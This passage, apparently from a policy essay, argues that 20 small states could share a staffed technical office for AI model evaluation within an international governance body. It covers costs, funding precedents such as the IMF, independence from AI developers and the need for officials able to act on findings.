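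A shared office could provide that for the constituency. Suppose it employs 15 people at $300,000 each, including overheads, and spends $1.5 million a year on computing and model access. The total is $6 million a year, or $300,000 per government. The office could run tests in the group's languages, brief the director and check the staff's summaries, though it could not repeat every evaluation of a frontier model. It could also keep one expert on duty at all times, which takes at least five people working ordinary weeks.

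$300,000 is still a lot for a country the size of Nauru, so the body's own budget should probably pay. The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It mentions help with members' technical capacity only under voluntary contributions, which donors can stop. The IMF offers a small precedent for giving large constituencies extra support. An amendment reprinted in the Irish Statute Book's *Bretton Woods Agreements (Amendment) Act 2011* (2011) allows rules that let a director elected by many members appoint two alternates instead of one.

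Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose sharing on a larger scale. They want middle powers such as India, Brazil and South Africa to pool money, share testing facilities and make companies meet common safety requirements before selling in those countries, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The 20 small states have little market power, but they could offer languages and test cases that the larger countries lack. Adan and colleagues recommend that every partner in joint tests get direct access to the models, lead part of the work and be free to publish. A small state should ask for those terms before it contributes data.

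The office would also need protection from the companies it tests. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. That is more than a hundred times what Barbados produces in a year. A valuation is not cash, but a developer of that size could easily afford to offer free services to all 20 governments the month before a vote. Some evaluators already rely on such help. One African project that tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic used free credits from OpenAI. The office should pay for its own access, and before governments instruct the director, they should declare what developers give them.

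Better tests will not help a government that cannot act on the results. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on assessments of AI systems in the Global South, concludes that the hardest constraint is institutional rather than technical. Its example is a landslide warning, which is useful only if the state can get it from a dashboard to a village. If the board suspends a model for attacking hospital networks, someone in each country still has to call the hospitals, find out which ones the attackers have already entered and get them working again. A shared office can advise on that, but each of the 20 governments needs at least one official who has the authority to do it and can be reached on weekends.
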